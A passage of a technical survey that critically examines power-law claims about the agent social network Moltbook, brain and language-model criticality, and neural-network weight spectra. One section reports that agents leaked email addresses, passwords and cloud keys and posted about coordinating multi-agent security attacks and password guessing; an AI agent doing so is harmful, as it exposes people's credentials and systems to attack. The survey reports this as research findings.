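The comparison with people is also rough. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite reciprocity rates of 30–60% for Reddit and 22% for Twitter. Holtz's 19.7% for Moltbook is close to the Twitter figure, but that figure describes who follows whom, not who replies to whom. There is clearer evidence of a difference in how often authors join the discussions of their own posts, which is roughly 30–40% of the time on Reddit and 8.6% on Moltbook.

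Larger discussions have some structure. De Marzo and colleagues found that, among discussions with 25 or more comments, only 13.2% consisted entirely of direct replies and the median depth was 3. The typical discussion is much smaller. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a median of two commenters in their data.

Holtz also found that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates of others. Seven templates, including advertisements for a cryptocurrency, made up 16.1% of all messages. The word frequencies followed a Zipf-like curve with an exponent s of 1.70, compared with about 1 for typical English. Holtz suggests that formulaic writing made the curve steeper.

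That is plausible, but the slope alone is not enough to establish it. The messages contain 92,297 different words, nearly all of them rare, and rare words can largely determine the slope of a line fitted to the whole curve. Huang and colleagues found the same slope of 1.70 for the rarer words in human answers. The count of duplicates is direct evidence of the repetition.

### Short paths and rewired networks

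*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports an average path of 3.44 links between agents and concludes that the structure supports a highly responsive ecosystem, but its other figures suggest otherwise. The average number of links and the density imply a network of roughly 380 agents, which has 366 strongly connected components, groups in which every agent can reach every other by following links in their own direction. Since there are almost as many components as agents, hardly any chain of links leads back to where it started.

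Short paths are also expected by chance. Holtz found an average path of 2.91 steps in a network of 5,981 agents with about 21 links each. If the links were random, each step would multiply the number of agents within reach by about 21, so reaching all of them would take about ln 5,981 / ln 21, or 2.9 steps.

*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) makes a more careful comparison, between a network of 17,417 agents and 161,320 links and a null model. Hou and Ji built the null model by repeatedly swapping the ends of links, so that A→B and C→D became A→D and C→B. This kept each agent's number of incoming and outgoing links but randomized its partners.

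The share of agents in the largest connected group was about the same in the real and rewired networks, so the number of links per agent is enough to explain it. The real network had more clustering than the rewired ones, meaning that two agents linked to the same third agent were more often linked to each other. It also divided more clearly into communities, but groups of three agents with reciprocal links were rarer.

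These differences rule out agents interacting with partners at random, but they do not establish friendship or coordination. Agents active at the same time see the same posts, which alone could produce clusters. Hou and Ji also found fewer closed triangles than expected, which is hard to reconcile with the higher clustering. However, they counted triangles in a random sample of 5,000 agents and measured clustering in the whole network, so the two results may not be comparable.

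### Changes to the instruction files

On Moltbook, researchers can read part of the cause of the agents' behaviour. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 41 archived versions of the site's instruction files and identified six changes during their 40 days. They then compared activity before and after each one, usually over seven days on either side. A limit on comments on 31 January had no visible effect. The other five changes coincided with larger shifts:

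| Date (2026) | Change | Activity afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Agents check the site every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts with any comment fell from 90% to 32% |
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first day | First-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 per agent |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main submolt | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
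| 25 February | Puzzles to verify agents, looser rules on following | Posts rose by 160% and the spam rate from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March | New checklist that puts replies on one's own posts first and discourages needless posting | Posts fell by 48%, authors' participation stayed at about 13% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents obey hard limits and explicit steps but largely ignore general advice. For example, the files had always recommended upvoting good posts, but the checklist did not include upvoting until March, and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes.

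The individual effects are less certain than they appear in the table, because every agent received each change at the same time and there was no control group. The ban on cryptocurrency promotion seems to have reduced such promotion by 83%, but its share of posts in the main submolt fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Total posting there must therefore have dropped by about 80%, so most of the decline was not specific to cryptocurrency.

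The first-day limits have a similar problem. New agents still made about 3.6 posts on their first day, so nearly all of the decline was in comments, which fell from about 29 per agent to 0.4, far below the 20 that the limit allowed. Comments were also falling across the site at the time, which probably explains part of the drop.

Some of the missing conversation may have a simple explanation in the files, which before March included no step for agents to check their own posts for replies. An author's absence is therefore poor evidence that the agent *could not* hold a conversation. The agents came back because a scheduler activated them and a checklist directed them to the site, although *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* describes their participation as discretionary social activity, like that of programmers who answer questions online in their spare time.

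### Li's timing method

Li tried to separate posts that people had prompted from those that agents made on their own schedule. The study covers 226,938 posts from the first fourteen days. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, whereas a person can prompt it at any time. For each agent, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by the mean interval. If an agent waits four hours every time, the value is 0. If it waits 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the mean is still four hours but the standard deviation is 5.2, so the value is 1.3.

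Only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts had enough data. Li classified the 15.3% with a value below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a value above 1.0 as human-influenced, leaving 29.9% in between. Li then looked for the first agent to post about each of six widely noticed topics, and four of these agents had usable timing records. The agents that first posted about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion posted irregularly, while the one that first posted the anti-human manifestos scored 0.88, in the middle range. Li concludes that people drove most of the famous content.

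The result is weaker evidence than it seems. Since 84.7% of all classified agents were outside the autonomous group, four agents picked at random would have a 51% chance (0.847⁴) of including no autonomous ones.

#### Other causes of irregular timing

Agents decide at each heartbeat whether to post, which makes even a fully automated agent irregular. Suppose that an agent wakes at fixed intervals and posts with probability p each time. The mean wait between posts is then 1/p heartbeats and its standard deviation is √(1 − p)/p, so the coefficient of variation is

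√(1 − p)

An agent that posts at half of its heartbeats scores 0.71 and falls in the middle group. It would have to post at more than 75% of them to count as autonomous.

Events on the site could push the value above 1. Moltbook shut down for about 44 hours in early February, and Li mentions removing only intervals shorter than a second. If the shutdown stayed in the data, an agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours for fourteen days would score about 1.02 and count as human-influenced. The change in the checklist on 5 February could also raise the value. Even without the shutdown, an agent that posted every four hours for nine days and then every 30 minutes for five would score about 1.19.

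Zerhoudi and colleagues timed the posts and comments of the 100 busiest agents that were still active near the end of their study. One agent had a median interval of 0.012 seconds, far too fast for a person. Yet 99 of the 100 had irregular timing, with a coefficient above 0.7, because they acted in rapid bursts separated by long pauses.

#### Content markers and the shutdown

Li compared the timing groups with signs of human influence in the text, such as promotional language and phrases that suggest a completed assignment. There was no significant association (p = 0.20), and the characteristics of the owners' accounts did not match the timing either. Li interprets this as evidence that the signals capture different aspects of human influence. That may be right, but it means that neither the text nor the account characteristics support the timing method. Li had no agents known to be autonomous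 or human-prompted to test the method on, and so relies mainly on the shutdown.

When the site restarted on 3 February, every agent needed a person to renew its access. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were operating the irregular agents. But the order in which agents came back reflects how quickly their owners renewed access, not who wrote the posts.

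Li's account of the restart is also inconsistent. Li writes in one passage that human-operated agents returned first and in another that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before people returned, and counts both as support for the method. Li also dates the start of the shutdown to both 31 January and 1 February, but only the later date gives 44 hours. The site may not have been fully offline either, because Li's data include 101 comments by four accounts on 2 February, and Hou and Ji downloaded their data that morning.

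Another argument is that the famous topics became rarer after the restart. Anti-human content fell about sevenfold, from 0.43% to 0.06% of posts, which Li attributes to the loss of human prompting. However, the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to the site's own instruction file, also became 3.9 times rarer. Consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency all declined less than that phrase did. A drop after the restart is therefore not specific to topics that people promoted.

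Timing was more useful for detecting coordination. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments that Li collected up to 5 February, nearly all of them on that day. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. This strongly suggests a shared script, and the inference does not depend on any assumption about how regular an autonomous agent should be.

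People influenced Moltbook, since they configured the agents and could post through them. But Li's method does not reliably show how much of the content people prompted, or rule out that the agents would have produced the same topics by themselves.

### Leaked credentials and talk of attacks

Researchers found the most concrete risks by examining what the agents had written. Zerhoudi and colleagues searched the messages for text formatted like passwords, access keys and personal data. They found 1,237 different email addresses, 55 possible passwords and a few apparent keys for services such as GitHub and Amazon's cloud. They could not confirm that any of the credentials still worked. Some were several days old when the researchers checked, and their owners may already have revoked them.

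They also selected 587 messages about attacks and grouped them by meaning. Of these, 206 fell into ten groups. The largest theme, with 122 messages, was how to design systems in which several agents carry out security attacks together, including how they should verify each other's work. Other messages described attempts to guess passwords. In one group of 15 messages, the same attack command failed every time because it lacked a required setting.

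*When Agents Talk* (2026) also classified content and identified 74 kinds of malicious activity and two dedicated spam campaigns. The distribution of comments per post would be the same whether the comments contained a working password or a greeting. Reading the messages has limits too, because an agent can describe an attack without being able to carry it out, as the failed commands illustrate.

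### What the regularities are good for

The statistical patterns on Moltbook still describe real features of collective attention. De Marzo and colleagues grouped posts by month, from February to August, and found that the growth in a post's comments slowed in much the same way in all seven groups. With an exponent of exactly −1, the proportional growth rate at ten hours would be a tenth of the rate at one hour. With the fitted exponent of −1.23, it would be about a seventeenth. This regularity could help a site's operators predict traffic or notice unusual activity.

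A heavy tail can also help moderators decide where to look. Zerhoudi and colleagues classified 688,418 posts and comments as toxic, manipulative or malicious, and ten of 30,528 authors wrote 20.5% of them. The automatic classification certainly contains errors, but the concentration suggests that moderators could remove much of the harmful material by acting on a few accounts.

Such patterns can arise without the agents sharing an aim. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) studied a different population of agents and reproduced its heavy-tailed attention with a model in which agents simply copy what is currently visible. Unlike in preferential attachment, recent visibility matters more in this model than accumulated popularity.

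De Marzo, Marin and Garcia draw one warning from the exponents they measured on Moltbook. They argue that the site's scale-free structure leaves no minimum threshold for the spread of misinformation, so it could reach the entire population through a few hubs. This is the epidemic result that holds only for infinitely large networks, and it assumes that the links pass information on. But the exponents describe comments, posts and subscribers, and the comment tail is not a clean power law. Misinformation may well spread on Moltbook, but measuring that would require following particular claims from agent to agent.

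The exponent for upvotes is more informative because it *differs* from the human one. On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook it has only about six times as many (10^0.79). De Marzo and colleagues tested four explanations:

- **Downvotes.** Large discussions might attract more disapproval, but downvotes were only 0.31% of all votes, and subtracting them left the exponent at 0.79.
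- **The author's standing.** Agents might vote for well-known authors instead of the discussion. The exponent stayed below 1 among authors with low, medium and high karma, the site's reputation score (0.91, 0.84 and 0.67).
- **Timing.** Upvotes might stop before comments do. However, posts had received more than 98% of both by the end of the first day, relative to their totals after three days, and the exponent stayed near 0.67 when the comparison used posts of the same age.
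- **Arguments.** Controversial discussions might attract replies but not approval. In fact, discussions with more agreement had a slightly *lower* exponent, 0.75 compared with 0.79.

The cause remains unknown. The checklist is an obvious possible cause, since it included commenting from the beginning but not upvoting. Agents that comment automatically and never vote might make up a larger share of the large discussions, which would lower the exponent. For example, if 60% of commenters upvoted in a discussion with 10 comments and 37% in one with 100, upvotes would rise from 6 to 37, which gives an exponent of 0.79. A general reluctance to upvote would leave the exponent at 1, because it would reduce upvotes by the same proportion in small and large discussions. None of the four tests checks whether the share of non-voting agents grows with the size of the discussion, but researchers could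 check this with records of which agents cast each vote.

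## Claims that brains and language models operate at a critical point

Discussions on Moltbook looked like a critical branching process on one plot, but their depth and width did not grow as they would in such a process. Neuroscientists have debated a similar claim for more than twenty years, that the brain operates at a critical point, the boundary between two regimes, where fluctuations of all sizes occur. Some researchers now make this claim about artificial neural networks. Much of the evidence offered for these claims consists of power laws.

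### Cascades and the exponent 3/2

Suppose each event in a cascade triggers m further events on average. Every cascade dies out if m is below 1, and some cascades grow without limit if m is above 1. The critical point is m = 1.

A simple case shows where the power law comes from. Each event triggers two more with probability p and none otherwise, so m = 2p. A cascade in which k events trigger others contains 2k + 1 events, the first one and two for each trigger. The probability of this size is

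P = T · p^k · (1 − p)^(k+1)

where T is the number of different trees that k triggering events can form. For k = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, T is 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, and for large k it grows in proportion to 4^k / k^(3/2). Therefore

P ∝ (4p(1 − p))^k · k^(−3/2)

At p = 1/2 the bracket equals 1, and only the power law with an alpha of 3/2 remains. At p = 0.45 (m = 0.9), the bracket is 0.99. Cascades of a few dozen events are then almost as common as at the critical point, but cascades of about a thousand events are more than a hundred times rarer. The average cascade at this setting has 1/(1 − m) = 10 events. At m = 1.1, about 18% of cascades never end.

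A system must keep m very close to 1 to show this power law over a wide range. In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed that some systems do this without outside adjustment, and they called the process self-organised criticality. In their model, grains of sand fall slowly onto a pile. The pile steepens until avalanches flatten it again, so it stays near the slope at which avalanches of all sizes occur.

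### The brain-criticality hypothesis

In 2003 the neuroscientists John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz recorded electrical activity in cultured rat cortex with arrays of up to 60 electrodes. They divided time into short bins and counted an electrode as active if its signal crossed a threshold. They defined a neuronal avalanche as an unbroken run of bins with at least one active electrode, preceded and followed by bins with none. *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* (Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra, 2026) reports that the avalanche sizes followed a power law with an alpha of about 3/2, up to the size of the array, and that activity in one region led, on average, to activity in exactly one neighbouring region. Both results match a branching process with m = 1.

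Supporters of the hypothesis propose that the brain stays near the boundary between two phases of activity because it works best there. A signal would fade before reaching other regions if m were much lower, while a much higher m would make so many neurons fire that the network would lose information about where the signal came from. Supporters also expect the critical point to improve information storage and computing power, and to widen the range of input strengths the network can respond to.

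Sipling and colleagues cite several later experiments that found exponents other than 3/2, and point out that the exponent often depends on the bin size and the threshold. A later analysis of recordings from cats, monkeys and humans found no power law in the firing of individual neurons, and a combination of two exponentials fitted the data better.

### Avalanches in recurrent networks

*Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ren and Feng, 2026) applies the avalanche method to LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and updates an internal state. Ren and Feng trained networks whose state held between 8 and 128 numbers to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using 28 random seeds for each size. They treated each number as a neuron and counted it as active when it was far enough from its average.

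In the smallest networks, avalanche sizes fell off exponentially early in training and followed a power law with a cut-off once training was complete. In larger networks, they generally did not follow a power law at any stage. The estimated m was close to 0.9 in the smallest trained networks and lower in the larger ones. Ren and Feng describe the small networks as near-critical, but the power-law exponent changed substantially when they moved the activity threshold. In the standard model of a critical branching process, the exponent should stay at 3/2.

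They also found correlations that last longer than a single branching process with m = 0.9 can produce. They propose that the network has a different m for each review, always below 1. Averaging over many reviews then produces both the long correlations and a power law in avalanche sizes. On this account, the power law can appear without the network ever being at the critical point.

The results do not show a link between criticality and ability either. Most networks reached about 87% accuracy whatever their size, although the larger ones were further from the critical point.

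*Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (Liu and Wang, 2025) reports power laws in the correlations between units in small networks that recognise handwritten digits, and calls the trained networks quasi-critical.

### A language model "at self-organized criticality"

*PLDR-LLMs Reason at Self-Organized Criticality* (Gokden, 2026) makes the most direct claim about language models. Attention is the part of a language model that determines how strongly earlier words influence the next one. PLDR models have an unusual attention mechanism that uses tables of numbers, which the model computes from the text using learned power-law exponents. Gokden trained ten PLDR models with 110 million parameters each and classified them as near-critical or sub-critical based on their training settings and loss curves.

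In physics, an order parameter is a quantity, such as the magnetisation of iron, that distinguishes two phases. Gokden's order parameter measures how much the internal tables change between repeated runs on the same 100 prompts, relative to their average value. The table below gives this parameter for the last internal table before attention, along with the average score on six multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing would average about 35%.

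| Model | Order parameter | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Four near-critical models, 8 billion training tokens | 0.000009 to 0.02 | 41.0–41.6% |
| One near-critical model, 41 billion training tokens | 0 | 42.6% |
| Two sub-critical models | 16 and 47 | 35.5% each |
| Near-critical settings, with a sudden spike in training loss | 184 | 39.2% |
| Two sub-critical models with such a spike | 18 and 44 | 36.3% and 36.0% |
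| GPT-Neo-125M, a conventional model | Not applicable | 41.9% |

The order parameter separates the five working models from the rest, and Gokden concludes that it can measure reasoning ability without a benchmark. However, the model with the highest value, 184, failed but scored much better than the other four failed models. The scores of the four near-critical models trained on the same amount of data differed by only 0.6 percentage points, and the best model also had five times as much training data.

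GPT-Neo, the only outside comparison, scored higher than four of the five near-critical models. Gokden notes that in conventional models the corresponding table is fixed in advance. The table's variation between runs would therefore be zero even in a conventional model with random weights, which cannot reason.

A flaw in training could also explain the two groups. During training, a language model receives a whole passage at once, and the software has to hide the later words while the model predicts the earlier ones. In Gokden's equations, the internal tables depend on the whole passage, and the hiding step comes afterwards. The tables could therefore leak information about the words the model is supposed to predict. A model that relied on this leak would have a low training error but would fail when writing new text, where there are no later words. The sub-critical models did have a lower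 training error, and the sample Gokden prints from one of them is a random sequence of words. A model whose tables barely depend on the text cannot use the leak. If this explanation is right, the order parameter detects the training flaw and not a phase transition.

Gokden's experiments show that some training settings produced working models and others did not. They do not measure avalanche sizes or critical exponents, so they do not test for the usual signs of self-organised criticality.

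### Thresholded noise and shared fluctuations

Avalanche statistics can also arise without cascades. In a coin-tossing game, a player starts at zero, adds one for heads, subtracts one for tails, and stops when the total first drops below zero. The probability that the game lasts 2k + 1 tosses equals the probability of a cascade with 2k + 1 events in the example above, at p = 1/2. The time that a randomly wandering signal stays above a threshold can therefore follow a power law with an alpha of 3/2, even though no event triggers another.

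Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe raised this possibility for brain recordings in *Can power-law scaling and neuronal avalanches arise from stochastic dynamics?* (2009). They found similar power laws in thresholded random signals and in the positive peaks of real recordings. Unlike the negative peaks used to define avalanches, positive peaks are unrelated to the firing of neurons.

*Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality* (Touboul and Destexhe, 2015) also studies simulated neurons, including a standard network of connected neurons in a regime well away from any transition. The network's avalanches had an alpha of 1.42 for size and 2.11 for duration, close to the values of 1.5 and 2 expected at a critical point. Both distributions passed the goodness-of-fit test of Clauset and colleagues, with p-values of about 0.99.

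In the second simulation, Touboul and Destexhe removed the connections, so the 2,000 neurons fired independently but shared a fluctuating firing rate. The exponents were 1.47 and 1.9. When they rescaled avalanches of different durations, the avalanches' average shapes also fell onto one curve, which researchers had taken as a more specific sign of criticality.

The exponent for durations has a short derivation. Let x be the probability that no neuron fires in a given time bin, and suppose that x changes slowly. An avalanche of d bins needs a silent bin, d active bins and another silent bin, which has the probability x² · (1 − x)^d. For any fixed x, this falls exponentially as d grows. But x varies with the shared rate, and in a large population it ranges over many orders of magnitude, which gives small values of x a greater weight, proportional to 1/x. The average is then

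∫ x · (1 − x)^d dx = 1 / ((d + 1)(d + 2))

with x running from 0 to 1. For long avalanches this is close to d^(−2), the same power law as in a critical branching process.

### Hidden causes and Zipf's law

Another argument for criticality starts from Zipf's law, in which an item's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. At any moment, each neuron in a group is either firing or silent, and researchers can count how often each combination occurs, as if it were a word. *Are biological systems poised at criticality?* (Mora and Bialek, 2010) calls Zipf's law "in a certain precise sense, a signature of criticality". Under Zipf's law, patterns that are a tenth as common are about ten times as numerous, so common, rare and extremely rare patterns each account for a similar share of the time. In most large systems, by contrast, nearly all the patterns that occur are about equally rare.

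Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta (2013) showed in *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning* that an unobserved cause that varies over time can have the same effect. For example, suppose a system has four hidden settings and spends a quarter of its time in each. The settings allow 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 patterns, and all the patterns within a setting are equally likely.

| Hidden setting | Number of patterns | Frequency of each pattern | Rank of the last pattern | Rank × frequency |
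|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 25% | 1 | 0.25 |
| B | 10 | 2.5% | 11 | 0.28 |
| C | 100 | 0.25% | 111 | 0.28 |
| D | 1,000 | 0.025% | 1,111 | 0.28 |

Rank times frequency is nearly constant, which is Zipf's law with s close to 1, even though all patterns within each setting are equally frequent. The law still approximately holds when the shares of time are unequal. If they are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the slope between the first and last patterns rises only from 0.99 to 1.18, because the number of patterns varies a thousandfold and the shares only fourfold.

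*Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data* (Aitchison, Corradi and Latham, 2014) applies this explanation to both neurons and words. For neurons, the hidden variable can be the overall firing rate. When the rate is low, nearly all neurons are silent and few patterns are possible. For words, the hidden variable can be the part of speech, since English has very few articles and many nouns.

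*Extrinsic vs Intrinsic Criticality in Systems with Many Components* (2023) examines models in which every unit interacts with all the others. At the critical point, fluctuations in these models are too small to produce an observable Zipf's law, but larger fluctuations in a hidden variable do. For this class of models, finding Zipf's law would therefore be evidence against criticality as the explanation.

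Researchers have also fitted statistical models to neural recordings and found that the best-fitting parameters are near a critical point. *Emergence of criticality in models of real neurons* (Carcamo and Lynn, 2026) fits a model to 146 recordings from mice, each covering roughly 1,000 to 10,000 neurons. The model has only two parameters, one for average activity and one for the strength of interactions. The recordings differed greatly in activity and correlation, but the best-fitting parameters were nearly identical for all of them and close to critical.

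Carcamo and Lynn trace this to the mathematics of the model. Near the critical point, a tiny change in the parameters causes a large change in the predicted activity, so a small region of parameters covers a wide range of possible measurements. The effect grows with the number of neurons, and in large populations many different measurements lead to near-critical parameters. The result still depends on real correlations. When Carcamo and Lynn shuffled each neuron's activity, the fitted models were no longer critical.

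### Correlations between distant words

Power laws also appear in the mutual information between words, which is how much knowing one word reduces the uncertainty about another. In real texts, it falls roughly as a power of the distance between the words. If each word depended only on the previous few, it would fall exponentially, which is faster. Some researchers have interpreted the slower decline as a sign of hierarchical structure, and others as a sign of criticality.

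The hierarchical explanation comes from a 2017 paper by Henry Lin and Max Tegmark. Suppose the words of a text are the tips of a tree in which every branch splits in two, with topics higher up and phrases lower down. Doubling the distance between two words typically adds two links to the path between them, one up and one down. If each link multiplies the correlation by 0.8, doubling the distance multiplies it by 0.64. For weak correlations, mutual information is proportional to the square of the correlation, so each doubling reduces it to 41% of its previous value. This is a power law with an exponent of 1.29, even though the correlation falls exponentially with the number of links.

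Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, used this kind of tree to test whether a power law indicates a critical point. Their main artificial language had 16 symbols and texts of 1,024 tokens, and they could calculate the exact probability of every next token without training a model. They varied the sampling temperature because a power law caused by a critical point should appear only near one temperature.

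A power law fitted better than an exponential at every temperature tested, and its exponent changed smoothly with temperature. The fit is less certain at high temperatures, where as few as three levels of the tree could be distinguished from statistical noise. The results don't rule out a critical temperature in trained models, where other researchers have reported one, but they do provide a null model that produces a power law without being tuned to a critical temperature.

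Real sentences do not fit the tree explanation well. Nakaishi, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures*, tested its assumptions on the grammatical trees of about a million English newspaper sentences, and then on Wikipedia and Japanese texts. All of them failed:

- Correlations along the grammatical tree fell as a power law, not exponentially.
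- The distance between words in the newspaper sentences grew only as the 0.72 power of their distance in the tree, not exponentially, because the trees branch mostly to one side.
- The contents of two branches remained related even when the categories at the top of both were known, which the type of grammar in Lin and Tegmark's proof does not allow.

Nakaishi and colleagues compared only two curves, a power law and an exponential, so their fits do not establish exact power laws. The slow growth of word distance is still enough to make the argument fail. They also fitted a grammar of Lin and Tegmark's type to the newspaper text, but the sentences it generated were too short to show the predicted long-distance behaviour. This casts doubt on studies that infer hierarchical structure from power-law correlations in birdsong, toddlers' speech and chimpanzees' tool use, where the sequences are about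 as short. The explanation might still hold for whole texts, with their paragraphs and chapters, but there is not yet enough annotated material to test it.

### Stronger tests of criticality

Physicists have a more demanding test than a single power law. At a critical point, the average size of an avalanche grows as a power of its duration, with an exponent g that depends on the other two:

g = (duration alpha − 1) / (size alpha − 1)

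| System | Size alpha | Duration alpha | Predicted g | Measured g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical branching process (theory) | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Connected neurons away from a transition | 1.42 | 2.11 | 2.64 | 1.50 |
| Independent neurons with a shared rate | 1.47 | 1.9 | 1.91 | 1.4 |

Touboul and Destexhe recommend this test because their simulations fail it. But passing it is weak evidence of criticality. If an avalanche's size is always its duration to the power g, the avalanches that last longer than d are the same ones that are larger than d^g. Counting them by size or by duration must then give the same number, and the formula follows from this. Sipling and colleagues cite several non-critical systems in which the formula holds.

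A critical point is a boundary, so a better test is to move the system across it. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), changing a control variable should change an order parameter, with power-law scaling near the transition. In 2005, Clayton Haldeman and Beggs used drugs to make cortical tissue more or less excitable, and the distribution of avalanche sizes moved away from a power law in both cases. This is stronger evidence of criticality than the original curve, but it does not show how narrow a range of excitability produces power laws.

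The width of that range distinguishes criticality from the explanation that Sipling and colleagues favour. Neurons use up resources that recover slowly and so act as a memory of past activity. In a simulation they cite, power laws persisted while the time scale of the resources varied about threefold, from 25 to 82 times that of the neural activity. If the power laws came from a critical point, a much smaller change should make them disappear. Sipling and colleagues propose slowing the energy supply of living neurons step by step to see whether the power laws persist. In language models, temperature is an easy control variable to change, but it affects only the sampling.

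Recovery time is another possible test of criticality, because a system at a critical point returns to normal very slowly after a disturbance. Touboul and Destexhe's connected network recovered within a few milliseconds, and took longer only when they moved it close to a transition. The fast recovery showed that the network was not critical, even though it produced power laws. Slow recovery alone is weaker evidence that a system is critical, since slowly changing resources could also cause it.

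In 2022, Beggs responded to such counterexamples by saying that criticality in a real brain must also arise from collective behaviour, involve correlations over long periods and support information processing. Independent neurons fail the first requirement. Sipling and colleagues argue that their slow-resource explanation meets all three.

The third requirement is also hard to use as a test of criticality. Touboul and Destexhe measured the variety of firing patterns in their connected network, a quantity that is supposed to peak at the critical point. The variety was high in the regime with power-law avalanches, even though that regime was not critical, and equally high in a regime where the neurons fired continuously without avalanches.

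## Power laws in the weights of neural networks

Some researchers have linked self-organised criticality to another set of power laws that they find in the weights of neural networks. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of the model can analyse them without running it. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney, who developed the best-known method, claim that the exponent of these power laws predicts how well a network performs.

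### Eigenvalues of a layer

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The layer's weight matrix W is a table with a row for each output and a column for each input. To compute an output, the layer multiplies each input by its weight in that output's row and adds up the results.

A layer amplifies some combinations of inputs more than others. For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs might have a weight matrix W with the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). This layer turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is three times as large, but leaves (1, −1) unchanged. The squares of these factors, 9 and 1, are the eigenvalues of the matrix WᵀW, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped. A layer with 1,000 inputs has 1,000 eigenvalues, and their distribution is called the layer's spectrum.

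There is a standard null model for the spectrum. If the weights are independent random numbers with variance σ², and W has N rows and M columns, nearly all eigenvalues of WᵀW/N lie between

σ² · (1 − √(M/N))² and σ² · (1 + √(M/N))²

as long as the matrix is large and N is at least M. In Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, the example of a small network is LeNet5, which recognises handwritten digits. One of its layers is a 2,450 × 500 matrix, so the largest eigenvalue of a random matrix of this shape would be about seven times the smallest. After training, most of the eigenvalues still fitted the random curve, which ended near 3.5, but a few lay between 5 and 25. In AlexNet, a larger image classifier from 2012, the random curve did not fit at all and the spectrum had a heavy tail.

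Martin and Mahoney interpret the heavy tail as a sign that training has built correlations of many sizes into the weights. They call this heavy-tailed self-regularisation because it seems to keep a network from merely memorising its training data. They could also produce the heavy tail in a small network by changing only the batch size, which is the number of examples used for each update. When they reduced it from 500 to 2, the network's spectra went from random-like to heavy-tailed and its test accuracy rose.

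### Predicting quality without test data

Martin's program WeightWatcher fits a power law to the upper part of each layer's spectrum, choosing the minimum by the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The theory predicts that a smaller alpha goes with a better network. Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*, combine the layers into one number, weighted alpha, which is the average of

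alpha · log₁₀(largest eigenvalue)

over all layers. In more than 50 image classifiers, it correlated well with published test accuracy.

The recommended range for alpha varies. Slides by Calculation Consulting, Martin's company, give 2 to 6 for well-trained layers. WeightWatcher's users read values below 2 as overfitting and values above the range as too little training. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) gives a healthy range of only 2 to 4, so a layer with an alpha of 5 would count as well trained under the slides' range but close to random under the paper's.

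*Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) extended the analysis to hundreds of models. The table gives R² within each of four series of image classifiers. R² is the share of the variation in test error that a straight line accounts for.

| Series | Models | R², weighted alpha | R², largest eigenvalue without alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
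| ResNet | 5 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| ResNet, larger collection | 19 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The power law helps in the two ResNet series, but the largest eigenvalue predicts slightly better in the other two. Other statistics of the weights can do just as well. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) reports that simple statistics of the weights predicted accuracy with an R² above 0.98 in a collection of 120,000 small networks. Weights contain information about accuracy, but a successful prediction from weighted alpha does not show that this information comes from the power law.

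Martin and colleagues do not claim to know what causes the power laws. They mention self-organised criticality and random multiplication during training as possible causes, and add that the cause may differ between networks.

### How random multiplication produces a power law

Suppose each step multiplies a quantity X by a random factor A. The logarithm of X is then a sum of many random terms, which tends towards a normal distribution, so X tends towards a log-normal. For example, let ln A be normal with a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If X starts at 1, ln X has a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 2 after 100 steps, and a mean of −20 and a standard deviation of 4 after 400. The distribution keeps changing, and almost every value shrinks towards zero.

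A lower limit changes this. In a 1953 model by the economist David Champernowne, random percentage changes in income produce a power law if incomes cannot fall below a minimum. In a simple version, each item's value doubles with a probability of 1/3 and halves with a probability of 2/3, except that it stays at 1 when it would fall below 1. In the long run, as many items move up from any level as move down from the level above. Since moving down is twice as likely, each level holds half as many items as the one below. The share of items at or above x therefore falls as 1/x, a power law with an alpha of 2, the value for Zipf's law.

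Adding a small random term B at each step has a similar effect, because it keeps X from dying out:

X′ = A·X + B

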